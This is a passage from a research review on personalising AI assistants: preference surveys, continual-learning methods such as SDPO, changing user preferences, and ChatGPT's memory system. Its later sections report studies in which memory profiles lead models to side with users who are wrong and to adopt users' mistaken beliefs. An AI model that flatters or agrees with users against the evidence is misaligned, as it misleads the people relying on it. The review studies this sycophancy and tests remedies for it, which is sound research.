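Kirk and colleagues showed the 530 participants the statements each had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave. Ninety-two per cent agreed that their statement still represented their preferences, even though the share who used language models every day had risen from 5 to 32 per cent. Almost half edited their statement, though most made only small changes. The only theme that became significantly more common was a wish for personalised guidance, which rose from 42 to 50 per cent of participants.

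This is good evidence that broad principles last. It is weaker evidence about detailed preferences, because someone who asked for honest and polite answers in 2023 could easily endorse that request again but now want much shorter explanations. People may also tend to agree with their own words.

Participants then rated six ways an assistant could learn about them. Each figure below is the average of their scores for usefulness, comfort and control, out of 100.

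| What the assistant learns from | Acceptability |
|---|---|
| Instructions the user writes | 76 |
| The user's ratings of its answers | 73 |
| Full chat history | 64 |
| Demographic details | 61 |
| Mood, personality or mental health | 50 |
| Facial expressions or eye movements, seen by a camera | 36 |

Kirk and colleagues call the first two methods active and the other four passive. Active methods averaged 74.2 and passive ones 52.5, so people accept being asked for information more readily than having it inferred. But the camera and the psychological information lower the passive average considerably. Chat history, which commercial assistants commonly use, scored within ten points of ratings. People considered it nearly as useful as the active methods and objected mainly to the loss of control.

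People found it acceptable for the personal model to learn from ratings. The model stores what it learned as ten weights, which users would not be able to interpret if they wanted to check them. The survey did not cover people's views on this.

### How accurate the simulated participants were

Kirk and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant, based on that person's details and written statements from 2023. In one version, GPT-4o read the participant's real conversations with the four models and ranked the models. In the other, it held its own conversations with the models before ranking them.

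Both versions' estimates of the models' overall popularity correlated closely with estimates from people's rankings, at 0.99 and 0.98. With only four models, though, a simulator can achieve a high correlation just by ranking the two with further training above the other two. The version given real conversations ranked the pooled model above the personal one, reversing the human result on the most important comparison for personalisation.

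The simulations did much worse at predicting individuals. GPT-4o named the person's favourite model in 40 per cent of trials when it read the real conversations and in 32 per cent when it held its own, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. Even people's own ratings and rankings of the same conversations agreed on a favourite only 69 per cent of the time. The personal model came first in about 31 per cent of human rankings, so a program that always named it would have done almost as well as the simulator that held its own conversations.

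Part of the problem was the order in which GPT-4o saw the models. After its own conversations, it ranked the first model best 45 per cent of the time and the last one 7 per cent. People ranked the model in each position best between 23 and 29 per cent of the time. Researchers can reduce the effect on averages by shuffling the order, as Kirk and colleagues did, but each individual judgement remains unreliable.

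The simulated participants also talked about different things. Many chose familiar policy debates such as universal basic income or remote work, while real people brought up abortion, immigration and recent news. The simulated messages were more polished and far more flattering towards the model. When real people became more flattering, the model tended to become more sycophantic in its next reply, but when simulated participants did, it became slightly less sycophantic. Simulated participants are therefore a poor way to study how flattery builds up over a conversation.

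The simulated participants were much more alike than real ones, as were the simulated editors in Gröner and Chiou's study. The gap in variety was greatest in conversations about emotional wellbeing, where real people varied most. This is the most serious fault for atypical users, because a method could do well in such a test and still fail people whose needs are unusual. GPT-4o is an old model by now and had only a simple description of each person, so better simulators are possible. They would need to be checked against individuals as well as averages.

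### Gains that an average can hide

The small gap between the personal and pooled models may be partly due to the limits of the experiment. An eight-billion-parameter model may be too small to make much use of an embedding, and 18 messages are few for learning someone's tastes across every subject. The ten shared sets of vectors also have to cover 1,500 people, so they may have captured common differences and missed rare ones.

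Some users could also gain more from tailoring than others. Li and colleagues prove that when a majority and a minority disagree, pooled training always misjudges the minority by more. Suppose nine tenths of users choose short answers 90 per cent of the time, and the other tenth choose them 10 per cent of the time. The pooled prediction is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 per cent, which is 8 points too low for the majority and 72 points too high for the minority. Information about the individual can therefore correct a much larger error for minority users.

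The average gain of 1.46 points from the personal model could mean that every participant gained 1.46, or that one in ten gained 14.6 and the rest gained nothing. Kirk and colleagues don't report results by age, gender, country or how unusual a person's preferences were, so readers can't tell these cases apart. There is some reason to suspect that the gain was uneven. When Zhao and colleagues split benchmark results by preference style, P-RLHF, the framework that includes P-DPO, greatly improved predictions for minority styles but did not improve them for majority styles.

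PRISM-X breaks its results down by type of conversation. People rated the personal model 2.7 points above the pooled one on controversial subjects, but slightly below it when they chose their own topic. This pattern fits the idea that personal information matters most where people disagree, but the variation between types of conversation was not statistically significant.

Kirk and colleagues have released the data, so other researchers could measure how badly the pooled model predicts each person's choices from 2023, then check whether the people it predicts worst gained most from the personal model in 2025.

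They could not do the same for disabled users, because PRISM did not record disability. The replies, like those in PReF's human test, were also too short to reveal much about many access needs.

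## Keeping up with a user whose preferences change

Most PRISM-X participants stood by the broad principles they had written two years earlier, but more specific preferences can change within weeks. Someone who enjoyed exploratory answers may start a management job and need short plans. An adapter trained on old documents, or a set of weights fitted to fifteen answers, will not reflect the change. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO), which keeps adjusting the model as the user talks to it.

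### How SDPO learns from the next message

A language model can often improve an answer once it has seen the user's reaction. SDPO uses this ability to correct the model's behaviour in later conversations:

1. The model receives the conversation so far, x, and writes an answer, y.
2. The user sends another message, o.
3. SDPO shows the same model the original request again, this time with o attached as guidance. The model doesn't write a new answer. It calculates how probable each token of its old answer would have been if it had known what the user was about to say.
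4. For each token y_i, SDPO compares this probability with the original one:

A_i = ln( π(y_i | x, o, earlier tokens) / π(y_i | x, earlier tokens) )

5. Training then makes tokens with a positive A more likely and tokens with a negative A less likely.

Suppose a user asks whether water is wet and wants only "yes" or "no". The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user complains. If the probability of a comma after "YES" was 60 per cent before the model saw the complaint and 6 per cent after, the comma's score is ln(0.06/0.6) = −2.30. If the probability of "YES" rises from 50 to 55 per cent, its score is 0.10. Training therefore discourages the extra words and barely changes the answer. When the user's next message is unrelated to the answer, such as a sum after a request for an email, the scores are close to zero and the model learns very little.

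Kleine Buening and colleagues also justify SDPO theoretically. Under idealised assumptions, the log-ratio for a whole answer, averaged over the user's possible replies, equals the user's reward minus a normalising term. But that term depends on the answer, so unlike the constant in DPO, it doesn't cancel when two answers are compared. The same average is, by definition, a Kullback-Leibler divergence that measures how much the answer changes what the user is likely to say next. An answer that always led to the same complaint could therefore score as high as one that always led to thanks. The experiments are better evidence for SDPO than this derivation.

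### Results with simulated users

Every test of personalisation used simulated users. In the first, Qwen3-4B, a small open model, wrote summaries for a user who liked concise, casual and beginner-friendly text. The larger Qwen3-8B played the user and also judged the results on 256 new prompts. Summaries from the model trained with SDPO beat the original model's more than 85 per cent of the time after 50 interactions, and more than 95 per cent after 200. The method trained on 16 interactions at a time, so the first 50 provided only about three updates.

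A real user would probably need many more messages. The simulated user was instructed to comment only on whether the answer suited its preferences, so each of those 50 interactions gave feedback on the same three things. The judge was instructed to ignore factual correctness, so the win rates don't show whether the summaries stayed accurate. The original model also did about as well as SDPO when its prompt described the user's preferences, although SDPO sometimes did better. SDPO is therefore most useful for preferences that users wouldn't think to state.

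For the second test, Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 1,500 interactions and introduced a new preference every 500. Claude Haiku 4.5 played the user and the judge, because smaller models were too unreliable. The user disliked emojis, filler praise such as "Good question", and long lists with heavy formatting. The model learned each new preference without losing the earlier ones. These preferences were easy to combine, though, since all three were for plainer text.

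In a separate test, the user's preference flipped after 250 interactions, for example from concise and casual to detailed and professional. Qwen3-4B quickly switched to the new style.

The only experiment that used real people's messages pooled them for training. Training Qwen3-8B with SDPO on 14,000 real conversations raised the model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, from 49.3 to 51.9. A model can evidently learn from real follow-up messages, but this result doesn't establish how well SDPO would track one person's preferences.

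### Speed and stability

The simulated user who changed style never changed back. A method that adapts this quickly might also adapt to a temporary change, such as a user wanting long answers for a single afternoon. Designers of any system that keeps learning have to choose how much weight to give the latest evidence, and a running average is the simplest way to see the trade-off.

Score each message as 1 if it suggests that the user wants short answers and −1 if it suggests long ones. The assistant's estimate, m, changes after every message:

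new m = (1 − w) × old m + w × latest score

Suppose m has reached 1 and the user switches permanently to long answers. After n more messages, m equals 2(1 − w)^n − 1, so it drops below zero once (1 − w)^n is less than 1/2. If the scores also vary at random with variance σ², the variance of m settles at σ² × w/(2 − w).

| Weight on each new message (w) | Messages needed to pass the halfway point | Noise variance of the estimate |
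|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 14 | 0.026 σ² |
| 0.1 | 7 | 0.053 σ² |
| 0.3 | 2 | 0.176 σ² |

The fastest of these averages reacts seven times as fast as the slowest, but its noise variance is about seven times as high. With a weight of 0.3, two misleading messages in a row will reverse the estimate. If one message in five is misleading at random, the last two will both be misleading 4 per cent of the time.

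The best weight depends on how often the user changes and how noisy the messages are, and both are unknown for a new user. *Statistical Priors for Implicit Preferences* (2026) shows the harm of reacting too slowly, using agents that learn which skill to use for each simulated user, whose preferences change abruptly after 250 rounds. An agent that relied on how often each choice had worked scored 33.5 per cent when preferences stayed the same and 17.9 per cent when they changed. A language model with no record of the user scored 24.5 per cent after the change, so an outdated record was worse than none. An agent that went back to trying other options when its usual ones began to fail did better.

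### Inferring preferences once or averaging over sessions

*POPI* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) treats a user's preferences as fixed. One language model writes a short summary of the preferences from whatever is known about the user, and a second model uses the summary to answer requests. During training, a summary earns more reward the better it helps the second model tell the responses the user preferred from the ones the user rejected. The system infers the summary once and reuses it for every later request, even with another company's model. The summary can cut the user information in the prompt by up to a factor of ten.

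Chen and colleagues acknowledge that preferences change, but assume they stay consistent for as long as the application needs. Once POPI has written the summary, new messages don't affect it. A developer could rerun POPI every month, but the method doesn't detect when a summary is out of date.

UPSHIFT looks for corrections that recur. When a user asks for changes to an answer, Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues (2026), in *UPSHIFT*, record the model's internal activations, the numbers its layers compute, for the first answer and for a revised one. The difference between them, d_s, represents what changed in session s. Averaging over all S sessions gives a direction for the user:

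v = (d_1 + d_2 + … + d_S) / S

When the user asks something new, UPSHIFT adds a multiple of v to the model's activations without changing its weights. A correction that appears in one session out of 60 keeps a sixtieth of its strength, while one that appears in every session keeps all of it.

Equal weighting makes UPSHIFT very slow to follow a reversal. After 60 sessions with one preference, it would take 60 with the opposite preference just to cancel the first. A single direction also can't represent someone who wants derivations at work and plain answers at home. Wang and colleagues recognise that a single direction may cancel conflicting preferences.

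The tests of UPSHIFT used 40 simulated users based on public LinkedIn profiles, each of whom had 60 conversations with the model. On new topics, the best version raised Qwen3-8B's Elo rating, a score calculated from wins and losses, from 1364 to 1605, a gap that corresponds to winning about 80 per cent of comparisons. But in a check on five users, a user's own direction beat directions taken from other users by only 32 to 72 points, or about 55 to 60 per cent of comparisons. Many of a user's recurring corrections were apparently ones that most users would have made.

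### How often assistants follow the old preference

*From Profiling to Synthesis* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark whose simulated users change habits without saying so. For example, a user who used to open articles with an opinion might start opening them with a story. The assistant has to carry out a task after a long conversation history, in which an exchange with relevant evidence occurs about once in 100 turns.

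All the models Song and colleagues tested did worse on preferences that had changed than on stable ones. In one case, DeepSeek-V3.2 opened an article with an opinion although the user had moved on to personal stories. The researchers' system, which searches the user's history from several angles and plans how to apply what it finds, got this right. But when another user switched from three meals a day to four, both systems planned three. The researchers' system beat the best alternative by 12.7 points on changed preferences and 11.8 on stable ones, so it mostly improved how history is used in general. The researchers score how many requirements each answer meets, but don't report how often a failure came from following the old habit.

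*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) measures whether assistants keep up with changing preferences. It has 4,245 multiple-choice questions about 360 simulated users, each with six months of conversations. When a preference has changed, one of the four wrong answers fits the old preference.

For example, a simulated restaurant owner likes to be comforted with stories, but after a fire at the restaurant and a national award, she prefers step-by-step plans. When she asks for a confidence boost before a radio debate, the correct answer is now three steps, and a story would be outdated. Her new preference is never stated in the conversation about each life event, although later conversations may reveal it.

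All 25 models in the main test chose the outdated answer more often than if their errors had been spread evenly. It made up 29.2 per cent of their wrong answers on average, rather than 25 per cent. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.1 per cent of the questions about changed preferences correctly and chose the old preference in roughly 15 per cent. But the models were only 2.7 percentage points less accurate on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, so most of their difficulty had nothing to do with change. The questions were also unusually hard, because Li and colleagues kept only those that five models got wrong without the history.

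A smaller test, with 200 questions about changed preferences, isolates the problem better. GPT-6 Astra scored 28.5 per cent with the full history and 27 per cent with only the relevant conversations, while Gemini 4 Argon scored 63.5 and 58 per cent. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised their scores by 22 and 11 points respectively. Both models often failed to infer the change from the evidence they had, whereas most human annotators inferred it on 52 of 60 questions.

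Searching the history made things worse. A standard keyword search found the conversation about the life event 18.5 per cent of the time, compared with 22.1 per cent for picking conversations at random. Someone describing a fire, for example, doesn't mention how they like to be encouraged, so a search for that preference finds no matching words.

A language model invented these changes, but Li and colleagues based their frequency on a 13-week survey of 160 people. Participants rated everyday preferences, such as food and work style, before and after events they had planned. After 17.5 per cent of the events, between two and five of six related ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Some of that movement may be ordinary inconsistency in how people answer surveys, and almost all the participants were under 40. Still, if about one life event in six changes several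 preferences, an assistant that assumed every event did so would usually be wrong.

### Lasting changes, moods and one-off tasks

*Personas Are Not People* (2026) gives a simple formula for separating the reasons why someone's behaviour varies:

Y = τ + s(X) + ε

Here Y is what the person does, τ is a stable level, s(X) is a response to the situation X, and ε is noise. A lasting change alters τ, so the assistant should update its long-term picture of the user. A bad mood or a one-off task changes s(X), so the assistant should adapt for now without changing that picture. The assistant should ignore ε. A running average combines all three in one number, so a week of urgent work can look like a permanent taste for short answers.

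Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, tried to measure how much of people's behaviour is stable. They collected three posts by each of 1,667 Reddit users, all from different forums, and had GPT-4o score them on 26 traits, including personality, values and attitudes to risk. Then they calculated the share of variance that came from stable differences between people:

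stable share = Var(τ) / ( Var(τ) + Var(s) + Var(ε) )

Differences between people accounted for 26 to 28 per cent of the variation in traits, and the other 72 to 74 per cent was variation within the same person. Harry and colleagues attribute the variation within a person mainly to context. They point out that the split was similar for all 26 traits and for two ways of extracting them, and that posts in a forum about suicide showed the expected signs of distress.

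But the calculation can't separate the effect of the situation from measurement noise, which may be large. The two methods' scores for the same trait had an average correlation of only 0.06, so they hardly agreed on which posts showed more of it. Agreement on the overall shape of each post's profile was much higher, at 0.71, but that could arise if both methods gave most posts a similar profile. The study also measures how people come across in forum posts, not how they want an assistant to answer. It gives good reason to expect variation between situations, but the 74 per cent figure shouldn't guide how quickly an assistant forgets.

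One practical approach is to require more evidence for a lasting preference than for a temporary one. *PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) inferred preferences from social-media activity. It counted one point for each explicit action that supported a preference, such as a like, and half a point for each implicit one, such as watching to the end. A short-term interest required 3 points, while a long-term preference required 20 from explicit evidence or 50 from implicit evidence. These thresholds are workable with more than 4,000 events per user, but few people correct a writing assistant 20 times on the same point. The data also covered only 30 days, which is too short to show that a preference lasts.

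The assistant can also ask the user whether a preference has changed. In *CAPTURE* (2026), participants judged whether each preference a system had extracted was genuine, temporary, specific to one context or incorrect. The system consulted these labels when it was unsure whether to accept a change, which was 7.1 per cent of the time. The tests treated every answer as correct, but real users' answers won't always be. Even so, a question such as "Should I keep answers this short from now on?" could settle in one message what takes 14 messages with a running average.

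### When users adapt to the assistant

An assistant's drafts can also change the preferences it is tracking. If the anchoring that Baumler and colleagues measured also affects how people write in the long run, the assistant will detect that effect as a change in the user's preferences.

Suppose someone naturally writes emails of 100 words, and the assistant drafts emails of 200. The user always cuts a draft halfway towards their own natural length and sends that. After each email, the assistant moves its target length 5 per cent of the way towards what the user sent, and the user's natural length moves 20 per cent of the way towards it. These rates are invented, but they show how the loop works:

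| Email | Assistant's draft | User's natural length | Length sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 words | 100 words | 150 words |
| 2 | 198 | 110 | 154 |
| 11 | 185 | 159 | 172 |
| Eventually | 180 | 180 | 180 |

The user has done four fifths of the adapting, but the assistant's records make it look as if the user has gradually come to prefer longer emails and the drafts now need no editing. An assistant that learned faster would have adapted more to the user, so in this case too much stability makes the loop worse.

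Some newer work guards against part of this. CAPTURE never counts the assistant's text as evidence of what the user wants, and *HABIT-Bench* (2026) tests whether a system mistakes a suggestion the user never accepted for the user's decision. Neither helps once the user's own words have changed. To detect that change, the assistant would need an occasional sample of what the user writes without an assistant's draft, to compare with earlier samples.

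The user may be happy with the longer emails. But in this example everyone's email length moves four fifths of the way towards the assistant's, so emails that began at 190 words grow by eight words and emails that began at 100 grow by 80.

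## Memory in commercial assistants and excessive agreement with the user

In June 2026, OpenAI introduced a memory system for ChatGPT, intended to keep its records of hundreds of millions of users current as their lives change over the years. But even an accurate, current record of a user's beliefs can lead an assistant to agree with the user when the user is wrong.

### How ChatGPT's memory works

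OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the announcement of the new system, also describes the two that came before it. The first, in April 2024, saved short notes during a conversation, usually only after a strong cue such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July". These notes tended to go out of date. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that goes through past chats and picks out information without waiting for the user to ask. At first this only supplemented the saved notes. The 2026 version is the first that OpenAI considers good enough to serve as the foundation of memory for all users, including those who don't pay. It now works in roughly four steps:

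1. The background process combines information from many of the user's conversations into one record.
2. It revises the record as time passes. "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" when the trip ends.
3. When the user starts a new chat, ChatGPT can add relevant information from the record to the model's input.
4. The user can read a summary of the record and correct it.

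In one of OpenAI's examples, a user who has returned to California asks for take-out that is still open. With an outdated memory, ChatGPT lists all-night restaurants in Singapore, while the new system suggests places near the user's home. The technology news site Thurrott quotes another example, in which the old notes could include both "I'm training for a marathon" and "I sprained my ankle".

Memories about trips and injuries are relatively easy to update, because a date or an event marks the change. A gradual change, such as a beginner becoming competent, has no such clear marker, and OpenAI's examples don't show whether dreaming can detect it.

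Users have some control over the record, but several of the controls do less than their names might suggest. According to OpenAI's help pages, "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT refer to something less often but doesn't delete the original source. "Delete and turn off memory" deletes the information in the memory summary but not past chats. The summary may also leave out information that memory can draw on, so users can't rely on it to check the whole record. When ChatGPT uses personal information in an answer, it may list the source below the answer, such as a past chat or a connected email.

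A temporary chat stays out of the user's history, but OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* explains that it can still use existing memories unless the user chooses "Unpersonalized" before sending the first message. OpenAI also trains ChatGPT not to store sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user asks. This protects privacy, but disabled users may have good reasons to want an assistant to remember such details.

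OpenAI judges memory by three goals: carrying useful information forward, following preferences and staying current. The test for the first goal gives the model credit for correctly using facts about the user. None of the goals covers cases where the assistant should leave out a memory that is true and current, such as when the user asks a factual question and the memory is only the user's opinion.

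Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) report in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* that Claude and Gemini have memory features too, and that Gemini can also use a person's web search history. They tested whether information about a user makes a model more likely to take that user's side.

### An experiment with two weeks of real conversations

In a study by Jain and colleagues, 38 students from 11 American colleges spent two weeks using a chatbot built on GPT 4.1 Mini for whatever they would normally ask an AI. On average, each student sent 90 queries in a conversation of about 34,000 tokens.

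The researchers then gave five models ten requests for personal advice. These came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In all ten cases the forum had decided that they were. ChatGPT rewrote the posts so that any of the students could plausibly have sent them, each ending with a question such as "Was I wrong for not reacting more enthusiastically?" The models had to answer in no more than 75 words, and they did so under four conditions:

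- with no other information
- with a student's conversations from the two weeks
- with a memory profile that a language model had extracted from those conversations
- with unrelated conversations of the same length, which contained nothing about any student

The researchers counted an answer as agreement sycophancy if GPT-4o judged that it did not suggest the user had done anything wrong. The table shows how often this happened with no other information, and how many percentage points the student's conversations or profile added.

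| Model | No information | Conversations | Memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

With a profile, GPT 4.1 Mini's sycophancy rose by 16 points, much less than Gemini's, but it had less room to rise. Without a profile, only 27 per cent of its answers suggested that the user was at all at fault, and the profile removed about 59 per cent of those answers. The equivalent figures are about 64 per cent for Gemini and 52 per cent for Claude.

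The increases come from a regression:

y = β₁C + β₂CU + β₃CM + β₄CL + β₅CML + scenario + error

Here y is 1 for a sycophantic answer and 0 for any other. C is 1 if the model had the added information, M is 1 for a man, and L is 1 for a liberal. U is the student's rating of how well the model had guessed their personality, from −2 to 2. The table reports β₁, which is the increase when U, M and L are all zero, so strictly it describes only the eight of the 38 students who were neither men nor liberals. The other coefficients were not significantly different from zero, so the increase may have been similar for everyone, but a study of this size could easily miss a difference between groups.

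### What the measure leaves uncertain

The profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer. Jain and colleagues suggest that this instruction may have mattered more than the information about the student, which would explain why the full conversations had much less effect on three of the models. Giving the models another student's profile with the same instruction would have helped to separate the two effects.

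Some of the increase had nothing to do with the user. Unrelated conversations added 5 points for GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini and 15 for Llama. For GPT 4.1 Mini, this was as large as the effect of the student's own conversations. Llama's results are less reliable because it responded to many of the long inputs with nonsense, which the researchers had to exclude.

GPT-4o's judgments matched the majority of three human judges in 81.5 per cent of a sample of 300 answers. The forum's verdicts may also not fit the rewritten posts, since the rewriting removed personal details that may have influenced those verdicts. But the models received the same ten scenarios in every condition, so doubtful verdicts wouldn't explain why profiles increased agreement. The measure may understate sycophancy, because an answer full of praise counts as not sycophantic if it contains one mild criticism.

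Jain and colleagues could not test the companies' own memory features because outside developers cannot access them through the models' programming interfaces. The 45-point increase occurred when Gemini 2.5 Pro received the researchers' profile and instruction, and Google's own memory might have a larger or smaller effect. All five models are also old by now, and the newest, GPT 5.1, showed no significant change.

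The same study looked at a second kind of sycophancy, in which a model reflects the user's point of view without openly agreeing. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini each explained a proposed government policy on subjects such as immigration and taxes, with and without access to the student's conversations. Students used a four-point scale to rate how closely each explanation matched their politics. On average, access to the conversations made no significant difference to the ratings. But each one-point improvement in how accurately the model had guessed a student's politics raised the rating by 0.20 for Claude and 0.12 for GPT 4.1 Mini. In this case, a more accurate understanding of the user led to more mirroring, so better memory alone would not solve the problem.

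### How a memory can lose the correction

Suppose a user argues that it is acceptable to read a partner's messages when worried, and the assistant explains why it isn't. A memory system might store only "User believes it is acceptable to read a partner's messages when worried". If a similar question comes up a month later, the model's context will include the user's opinion but not the assistant's objection.

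Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, found evidence that this happens. They built a test called MIST from 398 science and medical questions and 200 moral ones. For each question, a language model invented a plausible mistaken belief that would lead to a wrong answer. Two more models then played a user and an assistant in a short conversation where the user expressed the belief. Finally, the researchers asked the model being tested the original question, giving it either the whole conversation or the memories that a commercial memory system had extracted from it.

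They scored only the questions that the model had answered correctly without any history:

sycophancy = questions where the model switched to the user's wrong answer / questions it had first answered correctly

These are the results for GPT-5.2 with three memory systems that developers can add to their own assistants:

| What the model received | Science and medicine | Moral questions |
|---|---|---|
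| Full conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Memories from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |
| Memories from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Memories from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |

The conversations were identical in every row, so the higher rates come from how the memory systems processed them. The effect was small for science and medicine but large for the moral questions. These had only two options each, and Mem0 reduced GPT-5.2's accuracy on them from 94.8 to 55.7 per cent, little better than guessing. Other models had the same problem. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, switched to the user's answer 1.6 per cent of the time with the full conversation and 40.2 per cent of the time with Mem0.

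A further experiment separated the memories from the prompt that presents them to the model. It gave these rates of sycophancy on the moral questions:

| What the model received | Minimal prompt | Memory system's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 12.6% | 21.4% |
| Extracted memories | 27.7% | 31.2% |

Replacing the conversation with extracted memories added 15.1 points under the minimal prompt and 9.8 under the memory prompt. Switching from the minimal prompt to the memory prompt added 8.8 points with the conversation and 3.5 with the memories. Extraction did more harm, but the prompt's wording also mattered, which fits the suspicion that the instruction to personalise explains part of Jain and colleagues' result.

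Bensal and colleagues also varied how the simulated assistant and user behaved. When the assistant criticised the user's belief instead of supporting it, sycophancy with Zep fell from 24.8 to 15.7 per cent on the moral questions. With Mem0 it barely changed, from 43.7 to 42.1 per cent, which suggests Mem0 was discarding the assistant's criticism. When the user accepted the criticism, the rate with Mem0 fell to 6.9 per cent, because the user had now said something Mem0 would store.

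Memory could also improve answers. A correct belief from the simulated user often led the model to fix an answer it had first got wrong. So the models were following the stored belief whether it was right or not.

MIST plants a relevant mistake in every conversation, so its rates do not measure how often memory misleads people in ordinary use. Its simulated conversations were also less convincing than real ones. Most human judges found 76 per cent of a sample of those on moral topics at least partly realistic, compared with 94 per cent of real chatbot conversations.

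### When the right answer ignores the memory

Even a complete and accurate memory can be irrelevant to the question. Hu, Long and colleagues (2026), in *OP-Bench*, divide the unwanted use of memories into three kinds:

- **Irrelevance:** the assistant brings personal information into an answer that doesn't need it. For example, a user who often talks about cooking asks how HTTP differs from HTTPS, and the assistant explains it with recipes.
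- **Sycophancy:** the assistant supports a false claim, takes the user's side in a moral dispute, or confirms something that the user never told it.
- **Repetition:** the assistant keeps using the same few facts about the user, so its answers to different questions become very similar.

Hu and colleagues wrote 1,700 test questions for 20 users with long conversation histories and tested six models with four ways of supplying memories. Memory lowered the overall score by 26.2 to 61.1 per cent. The simplest method, which just looks up past text, did the least harm.

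A model without memory has an unfair advantage on the irrelevance score. It gets almost 100 because it has no personal information to insert, and it would do so even if its answers were useless to someone who wanted a personal one. The repetition score rewards answers for being different from each other, although a user who always wants the same format might like some similarity. Comparing memory methods with each other is more informative than comparing them with a model that has no memory.

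The researchers identified two likely causes. Memory systems returned stored facts even when none was relevant to the question, and the models then gave those facts more than twice as much attention as the question, after adjusting for length. Attention here means the weights inside the model that determine how much each token influences the next. Better search would help with questions like the one about HTTPS, but not with questions that only seem to be about the user's interests, because the stored facts it finds for those closely match the wording even though the model shouldn't use them.

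Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MemSyco-Bench*, test this choice more directly, with five tasks:

| Task | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|
| Objective facts | Not treat the user's belief as evidence |
| Scope | Not apply a preference where it doesn't belong, such as a taste for concise writing to a detailed team report |
| Conflict with evidence | Follow verified evidence over the user's memory |
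| Updated preferences | Use the new preference and ignore the old one |
| Personal recommendations | Use the memory |

The last task is a useful safeguard, because an assistant that ignored every memory would fail it.

All seven memory systems that Xiang and colleagues tested made the models less accurate on objective facts. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the stronger of the two models in the main comparison, answered 74 per cent correctly without a memory system and 56 to 63 per cent with one. They examined three systems in detail using the smaller Qwen3-8B, and 61 to 62 per cent of errors occurred after the system had found the right information. One system, A-Mem, always found both the evidence and the conflicting memory, but Qwen3-8B chose correctly only 26 per cent of the time. DeepSeek-V4-Flash got 83 per cent right with the same system, so a better model can handle much of this conflict.

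Updated preferences were hard for a similar reason. A-Mem found both the old and the new preference in nearly every case, but Qwen3-8B used the right one only 24 per cent of the time. The model's accuracy was 53 per cent when Mem0 found only the new preference and 26 per cent when it found both. OpenAI's approach of rewriting the record might help, because it removes the outdated version before the model reads it, but it would not help with a belief that the user still holds.

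### Remedies for excessive agreement

The simplest remedy is to warn the model that memories may contain opinions or misconceptions. Bensal and colleagues added such a warning to Mem0's prompt. This reduced sycophancy on the moral questions from 41.0 to 26.5 per cent, but slightly reduced accuracy on a separate test of recalling facts from long conversations, from 73.6 to 72.6 per cent.

Changing what the system stores worked better. Sycophancy fell to 20.3 per cent when Mem0 extracted information from the assistant's messages as well as the user's, and to 12.8 per cent when a short summary of what both sides had said replaced the memories. Both changes also slightly improved recall. The summaries were about as short as the memories they replaced, so the improvement did not come from giving the model more text.

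Neither change is ready for a product. To make Mem0 read the assistant's messages, the researchers had to label them as the user's, so the system often recorded the mistake and its correction as the user's own contradictory opinion. The summaries could not be updated, which would become a problem as conversations accumulated. Even with summaries, sycophancy was about twice as common as when the model had the full conversation.

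General warnings can also make an assistant too cautious. Xiang and colleagues told DeepSeek-V4-Flash to use memories only when appropriate. The instruction improved its handling of conflicts with evidence by 31.6 per cent when the model had the user's full history, but made personal recommendations 13 to 21 per cent worse across the systems tested. Asking "Are you sure?" after an answer was worse still and lowered average performance with every system. They conclude that the question made the model more likely to keep an answer that the memory had already shaped.

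Hu and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they tested five existing methods that filter or condense memories before the model answers. With GPT-4o-mini, the methods that most reduced unwanted personalisation improved the score by up to 20 per cent, but often lowered performance on questions that needed memory, by up to 8.5 per cent. The methods that preserved this performance improved the score by at most 6.7 per cent.

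Jain and colleagues propose that an assistant could compare its personalised answer with one it writes without any information about the user. If it finds the user blameless only in the personalised answer, it could point out the difference. ChatGPT users can already make this comparison themselves by asking the same question in an unpersonalised temporary chat, but this takes some effort, and people are unlikely to double-check an answer they liked.

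### Evidence that the effect depends on the task

Personal information doesn't always make a model more compliant. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, distinguish between a model's emotional tone and how readily it disagrees with the user. They tested nine models with and without a short description of an invented user, with details such as age, employment and personality. GPT-4o-mini compared the two answers to each question. The table shows how often it judged the personalised answer to have more of each quality, with 50 per cent meaning no difference.

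| Setting | Emotional validation | Hedging | Agreement in substance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open requests for advice | 65.8% | 70.0% | Accepts the user's view of the problem: 26.8% |
| Moral conflicts from Reddit | 63.8% | 68.3% | Accepts the user's view of the problem: 50.9% |
| Debates | – | – | Open to the user's position: 70.4% |

In the first two settings, the personalised answers were warmer and less direct. But in open requests for advice, they were more likely to challenge how the user saw the problem. In the moral conflicts, personalisation did not consistently change how much responsibility the models assigned to the user. In debates, the models became more open to the user's side.

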